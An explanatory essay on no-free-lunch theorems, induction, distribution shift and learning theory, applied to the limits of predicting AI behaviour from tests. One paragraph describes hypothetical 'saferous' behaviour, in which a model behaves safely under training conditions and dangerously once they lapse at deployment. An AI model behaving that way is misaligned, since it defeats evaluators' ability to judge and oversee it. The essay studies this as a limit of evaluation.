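# No-free-lunch theorems and what AI evaluations can predict about untested environments

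## Learning from samples and judging by tests

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. The no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that examples alone never determine the right answer for a case outside them, so every learning method depends on some assumption about how seen and unseen cases are related. People who test AI systems face the same difficulty. A developer tries a chatbot on a few thousand tasks before release to learn how it will behave on the tasks users bring afterwards, some of which may look nothing like the tests.

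### The vocabulary, with a spam filter

A spam filter does classification, which means putting each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The input $x$ is an email and the output $y$ is a label, "spam" or "wanted". Suppose a company has 10,000 old emails, each labeled by its recipient. The *target* is the true relation between emails and labels that the company wants to reproduce. In the simplest case, it is a function that gives every email exactly one right label. But two people may disagree about the same newsletter, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing data, lets the target be a probability for each label given the input and treats the exact function as a special case.

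A *learner* is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for predicting new cases. It picks the rule from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can return. One learner's class might contain only rules that add up a score for each word and mark an email as spam when the total passes a threshold. Another learner might adjust the millions of numbers in a neural network, which makes its hypothesis class far larger. To compare rules, the company needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but a company worried about losing an order could count a wanted email in the spam folder as ten times worse than a spam email in the inbox.

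What the company cares about in the end is *risk*, the expected loss of a rule on a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution $D$ fixes how often the filter will meet each kind of email with each label. For a rule $h$ and a loss $\ell$,

$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x), y)],$$

which with the plain 0-or-1 loss is just the error rate. The word has nothing to do with danger here. And a rule doesn't have a risk as such, only a risk on some distribution: the same filter might err on 1% of a law firm's mail and 15% of a nightclub's.

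Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has all the emails. The company therefore splits its collection into a *training set* of 9,000 emails, which the learner works from, and a *test set* of 1,000. Once the rule is final, the company counts its mistakes on the test set. If the rule gets 30 emails wrong, the company estimates the risk at 3%. The company needs separate test emails because a learner could simply store the training emails with their labels. It would then make no mistakes on the training set (assuming no email appears there twice with different labels), but that score wouldn't measure how well it handles new emails. If the company keeps adjusting the filter after checking it on the test set, the test set gradually becomes training data, and the score on it becomes unreliable for the same reason.

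Inferring an error rate of about 3% in use from 3% on the test set also requires assuming that the test emails and future emails are all *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) draws from $D$, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. The error rate on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of $R_D(h)$, and more test emails make it more precise. Either part of the assumption can fail. If 400 of the 1,000 test emails are near-copies from a single spam campaign, the draws aren't independent, and the test set provides only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. If the test emails are three years old, they may not come from the same distribution as today's.

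### Hume's problem

Expecting tomorrow's mail to resemble old mail is an instance of a general problem that David Hume raised in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. Logic alone can't justify that expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that "the course of nature may change". Experience can't justify it without circularity, because all arguments from experience already assume that the future will conform to the past. Henderson, in the encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. She also stresses that Hume never denied that people draw inferences from past to future, which he attributed to habit. Philosophers still argue about whether his reasoning shows induction to be unjustified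 or only unsupported by argument.

Even if we assume that nature is uniform, we still have to say in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue", which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies to AI testing. An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain time $t$, or if it is blue and first examined later. Every emerald examined before $t$ is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later.

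### The evaluator as a learner

Evaluating a finished AI system is also a learning problem, with the system in place of the emails. The inputs are situations, such as a legal question or a program to repair, and the outputs are what the system does in them. The evaluator's target is the system's behaviour across all situations. Her data are her test results, so the developer's test set serves as her training set. Her verdict, such as "it handles contract questions well" or "it refuses to help with poisons", is a rule that she extends to situations she hasn't tried.

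Her sample is always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ possible messages of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the questions in any test, and modern systems accept inputs of many thousands of words. She can choose which situations to try, though, which is an advantage over the spam filter's learner, which has to take the emails it gets.

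Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under deployment conditions the test did not include. (In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.) Kaur says this inference requires a sample large enough to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent those of deployment, and a pass that is evidence of a lasting property of the system rather than of skill at the particular test items. More testing of the same kind helps with sample size, but it does not help if the test draws on the wrong situations or the system can pass for the wrong reason.

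The last requirement raises Goodman's puzzle again. A model might score well on a set of legal questions, each with the relevant text attached. Reynolds points out that one could describe this success as "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the text is supplied", or "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding this month's case law. A thousand more questions from the same template may not help to choose between them. Goodman favoured descriptions with a long record of successful use. Reynolds doubts that any single criterion is enough, and asks only that evaluators state openly how they are extending the result, so that others can criticise it.

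*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) introduces the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while some condition $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. If $E$ holds throughout training and lapses at deployment, the examples meant to teach safe behaviour are equally good examples of saferous behaviour. The word is contrived, and perhaps no sensible learner would pick up such a rule. But confidence in that comes from a belief about which rules learners favour, since the training examples fit both.

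A benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) may also test only a bare model, while customers use a product that adds search tools and a human reviewer. Reynolds distinguishes between the benchmark answers, the product's output, the reviewed work and its eventual consequences, and argues that good evidence for each step isn't necessarily good evidence for the whole chain. For example, a sound study of reviewed memos may not show whether the benchmark score predicted their quality.

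### How the world can change after the test

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of cases in training or testing and that in deployment. Write $p$ for the first and $q$ for the second. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift hold one factor still while the other moves. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), though usage varies a little between authors.

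In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes ($q(x) \neq p(x)$) but their relation to the labels doesn't ($q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$). For example, the company opens an office in Lisbon and half its mail now arrives in Portuguese, but what people consider spam stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the program's training data included no cartoons.

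In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of cases within each class stays the same, $q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)$. Say the filter misses 10% of spam and misfiles 1% of wanted mail. When spam is 20% of all mail, the error rate is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 2.8\%$. If spam rises to 60%, the error rate more than doubles to $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 6.4\%$, even though the filter and the kinds of email within each class haven't changed.

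In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so $q(y\mid x) \neq p(y\mid x)$. In the cleanest case, the input distribution stays the same, with $q(x) = p(x)$. For example, the company drops a supplier, and the supplier's weekly newsletter, which staff used to want, is now spam. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a two-class problem in which every label probability flips, so previously right answers become wrong. The inputs may look the same as before and give no sign of the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from data, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

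For the evaluator of an AI system, however, the "labels" are the system's own responses. If the developer leaves the system unchanged, and $x$ includes everything the system receives (instructions, tools, documents it looks up), then $p(y\mid x)$ doesn't change, and an untested environment is a case of covariate shift. But a fixed response to a situation doesn't help an evaluator who has never observed that response. Evaluators also rarely record all of $x$. When a customer connects the system to a new database that isn't in the test record, the same question can get a different answer, which will look like concept shift to the evaluator.

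### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Test results can also describe a system's *capabilities*, meaning what it can do, or its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. This bias makes its allocations worse than the ones it is capable of making.

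They also show that the two call for different mathematics. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, models the chance of success on a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong or too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, and success peaks in a band between two limits. One of their test items offers \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, or a 1% chance of \$500. On average these pay \$10, \$15 and \$5. A system that is too timid takes the first and one that is too reckless takes the last, and both lose money on average compared with the middle option.

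A single success can show that a system has a capability, provided that luck or a memorised answer doesn't explain it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because the system might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes "competence", which is having a capability, from "performance", which is successfully displaying it. A claim about propensity concerns how often a system does something, and it means little unless it specifies the range of situations. Even a thousand observations in one setting may be a poor guide to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that knowing a system can complete a task is little help in predicting when it will attempt it.

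CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI requires providers to assess propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact), as well as capabilities. The tools for measuring propensities are new, however. Romero, Li and colleagues released scoring guides and test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to narcissism, only in October 2026, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

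### Evidence from outside and inside the system

Most of these tests are *behavioural evaluations*, also called black-box evaluations, which judge a system only by its outputs and actions. *White-box evidence* comes from the system's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), or the training process. White-box evidence is attractive because two systems can give the same results on every test and still differ internally. The parameters also determine how the model responds to every input, including untested ones, apart from any randomness the developer builds in.

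But nobody can yet work out the responses from the parameters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They add that the techniques for explaining a model's inner workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Researchers also record activations on particular inputs, so activations are one more sample from the cases tried, and someone still has to argue that the same internal pattern means the same thing in untested cases. An evaluator with full access to a system's internals therefore still needs assumptions, though perhaps weaker ones than an evaluator who sees only its answers.

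Bengio and colleagues also report a gap between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and how they perform in the world. It therefore matters in practice which assumptions let us predict from test results how a system will perform in an untested environment, and whether those assumptions are credible.

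## No learner is best when all possible targets count equally

The no-free-lunch theorems give the expected error rate of a learner that makes no assumption about how unseen cases relate to seen ones. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), David Wolpert proved that pure reasoning cannot justify expecting a rule that fits its training data to do well on other data, so anyone who relies on such a rule is assuming something about the physical universe. In 1994 Schaffer published a version called the "conservation law for generalization performance", under which whatever a learner gains on some targets, it loses on others. The best-known statement is in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

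### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds. If these three features determine whether a bowl is tasty, the target is a list of eight labels, one for each kind, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible lists.

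Someone tastes six of the eight kinds and finds them all bad. The two kinds she hasn't tried are both hot and bright, and one of them reeks. Four of the 256 lists match her results, and they differ only in how they label the two untasted kinds. A learner has to pick one of these four labellings. The table gives the error on the untasted kinds for three possible predictions.

| True labels of the untasted kinds | Learner predicts both bad | Learner predicts only the reeking one tasty | Learner predicts both tasty |
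|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the reeking one tasty | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the other one tasty | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both tasty | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After six bad bowls, most people would predict two more bad ones. A learner that predicts two tasty bowls only because the first six were bad has the same average error, and so does a learner that picks the one labelling missing from the columns.

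The same result holds when the six bowls aren't all bad. The 256 lists fall into 64 groups of four, one for each possible outcome of the six tastings. Whatever a learner predicts after each outcome, its error averages 50% within every group, and therefore over all 256 lists.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version closer to Hume's bread. Each morning, a learner predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether the previous breakfasts were. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

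### The general count

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the count for any finite problem. Say there are $n$ inputs and $k$ labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs. A target that agrees with these observations can still assign any of the $k$ labels to each of the $n-m$ unseen inputs, so $k^{n-m}$ targets remain. Now pick one unseen input and fix its label. The other $n-m-1$ unseen inputs are still free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the remaining targets assign that label, and the number is the same for every label. Whatever the learner predicts for this input, it is right for a fraction

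$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

of the remaining targets. Its average error is $1 - 1/k$, the same as for blind guessing, and that completes the proof. For the oatmeal, $n=8$, $k=2$ and $m=6$, so four targets remain and two of them call any given untasted kind tasty.

The same paper has an example with larger numbers. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These observations leave $19^{16}$ possible functions, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible outputs for 0 occurs in about 15 quintillion of them, so the count doesn't favor 0, the answer most people would guess. For example, the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19 fits all three observations but is 9 when $x = 0$. This function looks contrived, but the count gives no extra weight to functions that look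 natural.

More data rules out some targets, but those that remain are still evenly split among the possible answers at each unseen input. After the learner has seen the answers at 18 of the 19 inputs, 19 functions remain, one for each possible answer at the last input. Holding back some of the data as a test doesn't help either. A learner could try random functions that fit the training data until one also passes the test, but that function is only guaranteed to match the target on the training and test inputs. On all other inputs, it is still no better than chance.

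### Why Wolpert counts only unseen inputs

The theorem concerns *off-training-set error*, the error rate counted only on inputs that were not in the training data. For a target $f$, a rule $h$, training data $d$ with inputs $d_X$, a loss $L$ and a distribution $\pi$ over inputs, it is

$$C_{\text{OTS}}(f,h,d) = \frac{\sum_{x \notin d_X} \pi(x)\, L(f(x),h(x))}{\sum_{x \notin d_X} \pi(x)}.$$

The denominator rescales the weights of the unseen inputs so that they add up to 1. With two labels and the 0-or-1 loss, every learner's expected off-training-set error is 1/2 when we average uniformly over targets. This holds for any distribution of inputs and any sample that leaves some inputs unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that it also holds for partly random labels if each input's probability of being "tasty" is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

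Ordinary risk includes inputs that the learner has already seen. Wolpert leaves them out because a learner can get them right from memory. Suppose the spam filter that stores its training emails tosses a coin for everything else. Its off-training-set error is 50%. If 40% of future mail repeats training emails exactly, its risk is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$, although it has learned nothing about new mail. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert originally argued that off-training-set error was the more natural measure. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, takes a milder view, calling it a tool for separating memory from generalization that is neither right nor wrong.

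In large problems, expected risk and expected off-training-set error are often nearly equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million. This seems to put the no-free-lunch theorems in conflict with learning theory, which contains many proofs that certain learners probably achieve risk close to the lowest their hypothesis class allows, whatever the target is.

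A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose we choose a single rule before seeing any data and test it on 20 different inputs, each with two possible labels. If all targets count equally, the rule gets all 20 right with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. This is consistent with the result from learning theory that a bad rule rarely passes such a test. But under equal weighting, a rule that does pass has been lucky, and on average it will get half of the remaining inputs wrong. An evaluator who concludes that an AI system is reliable because it passed 20 tests is assuming, reasonably, that reliable systems were not extremely rare to begin with.

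Wolpert's 1996 paper shows that, without an assumption about targets, one cannot infer that off-training-set error is probably low from a large training set, few training errors and a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how rich a hypothesis class is). Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, attributes much of the apparent conflict with learning theory to what each calculation holds fixed. Learning theorists usually fix the target and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a person with a real problem knows the data but not the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the standard guarantee only ensures a result close to the best rule in the hypothesis class. When the guarantee is tight and all targets count equally, even that best rule can be expected to err on about half of all inputs, so the guarantee is true but useless.

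The theorem also requires that every guess have the same average loss when all true values are equally likely. Suppose a learner predicts ratings from 1 to 5, and the loss is the squared difference between the guess and the true rating. If all five ratings are equally likely, always guessing 3 gives an average loss of 2, while always guessing 1 gives an average loss of 6. Always guessing 3 is better even though it uses no information about the target. Wolpert calls exceptions of this kind free lunches.

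### Performance as alignment

Wolpert derives the theorems from a more general formula, which doesn't assume that all targets are equally likely. For given training data $d$, a learner's expected off-training-set error is

$$\mathbb{E}(C \mid d) = \sum_{f}\sum_{h} P(h \mid d)\, P(f \mid d)\, C_{\text{OTS}}(f,h,d).$$

Here $P(h\mid d)$ is the probability that the learner returns rule $h$ when it receives the data $d$. It describes the learner completely and doesn't depend on the target. $P(f\mid d)$ is the probability that the target is $f$ given the data, whichever learner is used. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, weights each pair by the error it produces, and adds up the results. This sum is an inner product, which measures how well two lists of numbers line up, so Wolpert describes a good learner as one that is "aligned" with the actual distribution of targets.

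Take the oatmeal again. Suppose that in the real world, after six bad bowls, there is a 70% chance that both untasted kinds are bad, and a 10% chance of each of the other three labellings. A learner that predicts two bad bowls has an expected error of

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 20\%,$$

and one that predicts two tasty bowls has an expected error of 80%. In a world where "both tasty" has the 70% chance, the two figures swap. If each labelling has a 25% chance, both learners are back at 50%. Nobody could work out any of these figures by studying the learner alone.

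Wolpert and Macready proved a corresponding result for optimisation in 1997. They showed that every method of searching for a function's lowest value does equally well when averaged over all possible functions, including a method that always moves towards higher values.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learners. The user sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and counts its mistakes on the part set aside. She usually repeats this with different parts, then picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes. *Anti-cross-validation* follows the same steps but picks the candidate with the most mistakes. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of candidates, one using cross-validation and the other anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure turns data into a rule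 in a fixed way, so it is itself a learner, and the theorem applies to it. The two procedures therefore have the same off-training-set error when averaged uniformly over targets.

Wolpert often expresses this by saying that there are "as many" targets on which the first scientist beats the second as the reverse. The quotation marks are needed because each win is weighted by its size. Suppose there is one unseen input with three possible labels. Learner A always predicts the first label. Learner B picks a label at random, so its expected error is 2/3 whatever the target. If the first label is correct, A's error is 2/3 lower than B's. If either of the others is correct, A's error is 1/3 higher. A wins on fewer targets but by a larger margin, so the two learners have the same average error. Wolpert speculates that lopsided comparisons like this may one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation.

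He doesn't recommend the opposite method. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would use it, and admits that it is hard to construct targets on which it wins. He points out that our trust in held-out tests must rest on some assumption about targets, which nobody has managed to write down. Researchers rarely argue about this assumption, though they argue about most others in machine learning, such as whether to favour smooth or simple rules. A company that buys whichever AI model scored best on a hidden benchmark relies on the same assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, however, think cross-validation is justified relative to the candidates the user supplies, assuming the data are i.i.d.

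### The objection to equal weighting

Apart from the inner-product formula, all these results count every target equally. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, that this weighting is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this view, the theorem shows only that no learner beats chance when the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest. In the oatmeal case, giving all 256 lists the same weight is the same as tossing a fair coin for each of the eight labels, so knowing six of them doesn't help predict the other two. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of blue and green skies is equally likely, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

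Wolpert first replies that it isn't enough to say the real world is non-uniform. A non-uniform weighting of the targets could favour any learner, including anti-cross-validation, so the user of a particular learner has to argue for a weighting that suits it. He supports this by comparing all possible priors, meaning all possible ways of weighting the targets. "As many" priors favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A.

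The first half of this reply seems right as far as it goes, but the step from targets to priors adds little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that it only moves the problem, because we can now ask why all priors should count equally. The mathematics supports their objection. The key step in Wolpert's proof of the optimisation version is that a uniform average over all priors gives every target the same weight, which is the uniform prior again.

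If all sequences of problems count equally, a learner's success on past problems is no evidence that it will do well on the next one. The same counting argument applies. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* treats each past problem as one observation and the next problem as an unseen input. Under equal weighting, every possible next problem is as likely as it was before the past ones were observed. A critic who rejects equal weighting of targets can reject equal weighting of sequences too.

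In his later papers, Wolpert puts more stress on a different reply, that the uniform weighting is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the universe. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz had read him as giving the uniform prior a privileged status. Wolpert rejects this reading in his 2021 paper and suggests that Schurz favours a prior of his own. Schurz denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that in 1996 Wolpert called uniform distributions "the average case (!)", which does sound like giving them a privileged status.

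Wolpert also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a learner is good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it on Wolpert, because his claim that all learners are equivalent depends on a uniform weighting that he hasn't justified. They doubt that a probability distribution over targets has a clear meaning here. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating the uniform distribution as the neutral choice. If they are physical chances, someone would have to explain what process draws the targets.

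I side with the critics on equivalence, but a narrower version of Wolpert's point holds. Someone can know that the world is not uniformly random and still not know which learner to use. Lattimore and Hutter note that all learners are equal even under some non-uniform distributions, those with certain symmetries.

### What follows and what does not

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker theorem that needs no weighting of targets. A learner is *data-only* if its output depends only on the data. For every data-only learner, there is a target on which it does badly and some other data-only learner does well. With two labels, the learner's error averages 50% over all targets, so it must be at least 50% on some target. A second learner that ignores the data and always returns that target makes no mistakes on it. In this proof the uniform average is just a tool, as Wolpert maintains, and the proof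 doesn't assume that targets are equally likely.

The second learner is absurd, since it has the answer built in. But that is enough to show that no data-only learner is universal. Each one has an inductive bias, and the bias costs it some targets that another learner could have handled. (Textbooks prove related results for the worst case, with ordinary risk in place of off-training-set error.)

The theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good in our world, as Wolpert explicitly said in 1996. Under his formula, learners are equal only for special distributions of targets, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ours is one of them. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticizes researchers for often citing Wolpert's paper, without having read it, to support the claim that one model can't be the best at everything. The post summarizes the theorem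 as "You can't learn from data without making assumptions". The theorem doesn't rule out that a single learner suits every task anyone cares about.

The theorems also don't imply that general intelligence is impossible, although Lattimore and Hutter report that people often use them to argue against general-purpose algorithms. Almost all the targets in the count have no pattern. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about a trillion inputs, so a target is a list of about a trillion labels. Fewer than one in 500,000 of these lists has a description even 20 bits shorter than the list itself. Lattimore and Hutter consider problems without patterns no more interesting than predicting coin flips. A system could fail on all of them and succeed on every task that people want done without contradicting the theorems. Wolpert applies the same theorems to human scientists, who also fail on most of the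 universes in the count.

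## What worst-case guarantees can and cannot promise

Averaging over targets requires weighting them, and much of the dispute over Wolpert's theorem is about who may choose the weights. Learning theorists usually avoid the choice by bounding a learner's loss on the target where it does worst. That bound holds whichever target is true, so it doesn't depend on how likely each target is.

### Minimax, average and regret

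In the earlier example of the six bad bowls of oatmeal, learner A predicts that both untasted kinds are bad, and learner B tosses a coin for each. The table gives their expected errors on three possible targets, followed by four ways of scoring the learners.

| | Both bad | Only the reeking one tasty | Both tasty | Uniform average | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Worst case | Largest regret |
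|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learner B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the *minimax* standard, we choose the learner whose worst loss is smallest, which is B. The average-case standard requires a prior. With equal weights the learners tie, but someone who gives "both bad" a weight of 0.8 prefers A by a wide margin. *Regret* is a learner's loss minus the loss of the best competitor on the same target. If A and B are the only competitors, A has a regret of 0.5 when both kinds are tasty and B has a regret of 0.5 when both are bad, so they tie again.

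None of these standards is obviously the right one. Minimax depends only on each learner's worst target, so it would still favour the coin if A's errors were 0, 0 and 0.51. An average depends on its weights. If we move the 0.8 to "both tasty", A's average error rises to 0.85. Regret depends on which learners are compared. If we add a learner C that always predicts two tasty bowls, A's largest regret rises to 1 while B's stays at 0.5, so regret now favours B even though neither A nor B has changed.

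One advantage of a worst-case guarantee is that it also bounds a learner's average loss under any prior. A learner with an acceptable worst case is therefore acceptable on average too, but such a learner is hard to find.

### A task that defeats a given learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove a no-free-lunch theorem of this worst-case kind. Let $A$ be any learner for a problem with two labels, and let $m$ be a sample size no larger than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a target $f$ and a distribution $D$, labelled by $f$ without any noise, such that

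$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\left[R_D(A(S)) \geq \tfrac{1}{8}\right] \geq \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

Here $S$ is the training sample and $A(S)$ is the rule that the learner returns. So on this task the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more, even though a learner that always returns $f$ would make no mistakes. The error rate is the ordinary risk, which counts memorised inputs as well as new ones. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem for a computer proof checker.

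Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory Lecture 4*, gives a one-page proof that a learner that sees at most half of the inputs has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some target. In the proof, all inputs are equally likely, and a fair coin toss fixes the label of each. A new case lies outside the learner's sample with probability at least 1/2. The learner is wrong about such cases half the time, because it has seen nothing that depends on their coin tosses. Its expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Since this is an average over targets, at least one target $f$ must give an expected error of at least 1/4.

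It remains to turn this expectation into a probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's error on $f$ is 1/8 or more. In those cases the error is at most 1, and in all others it is below 1/8, so

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \leq p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot \tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \geq \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

The constants look mild only because the learner may see up to half of all inputs. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask the reader to show that if there are at least $k$ times as many inputs as examples, some target gives the learner an expected error of at least $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2k}$. With 40 yes-or-no features and a million examples, $k$ is about 1.1 million, so the bound is within a millionth of 1/2.

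The proof only rules out a guarantee that covers every target. It does not specify $f$, which depends on the learner and, for a sensible learner, may be a patternless list of labels that nobody will ever encounter.

### Restricting the class

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest using prior knowledge to restrict the hypothesis class, which excludes the targets on which the learner would fail. Suppose the email company has a list of a million candidate filters and assumes that one of them is perfect. Its learner returns any filter on the list that gets all $n$ training emails right. If the emails are independent, a filter with an error rate above 5% gets them all right with probability below $0.95^n$, so the chance that at least one such filter does so is at most $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.95^n$. With 360 emails, this is less than 1%.

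So the learner has at least a 99% chance of returning a filter that errs on at most 5% of mail. This holds for every distribution of emails on which some filter on the list is perfect, no matter how many different emails are possible. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. A class of functions is PAC learnable if, for any error level and any chance of failure, some finite number of examples is enough for every distribution on which some function in the class is perfect. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs isn't PAC learnable, because every finite sample contains less than half of the inputs.

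Many useful classes are infinite, so counting their rules isn't enough. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class, or *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a class of spam filters might all score emails in the same way and mark an email as spam if its score reaches a threshold, which differs between filters. If one email scores 5, a threshold of 4 gives "spam" and a threshold of 6 gives "wanted", so the class shatters it. But if two emails score 3 and 7, no threshold marks the first as spam and the second as wanted. The VC dimension is 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds.

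Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. The dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but they also describe a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

The coin-toss proof also works when the class shatters a set of $2m$ inputs. We toss coins for the labels of those inputs, and whatever the labels turn out to be, some rule in the class matches them. Knowing that the target belongs to the class therefore doesn't help a learner with $m$ examples.

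If the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, the class can label $n$ inputs in only about $n^d$ of the $2^n$ possible ways. Thresholds, for example, can label 20 emails with different scores in 21 of 1,048,576 ways. An infinite class then behaves much like a short list, and a version of the argument for finite lists applies. This leads to what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: with two labels and the 0-or-1 loss, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To get the error below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples if some rule in the class is perfect. If none is, the learner needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's error.

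Even with such a guarantee, the best rule in the class may be bad. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's risk into the *approximation error*, which is the lowest risk of any rule in the class, and the *estimation error*, which is the rest. More data reduces only the estimation error. Suppose email scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the spam is exactly the mail scoring between 4 and 6. The best threshold filter marks nothing as spam and errs on 20% of mail, and ten million more examples wouldn't improve it. The class of intervals contains a perfect filter, but the company has to think of using intervals. It could also use a much larger class, which is more likely to contain a good rule but needs more examples.

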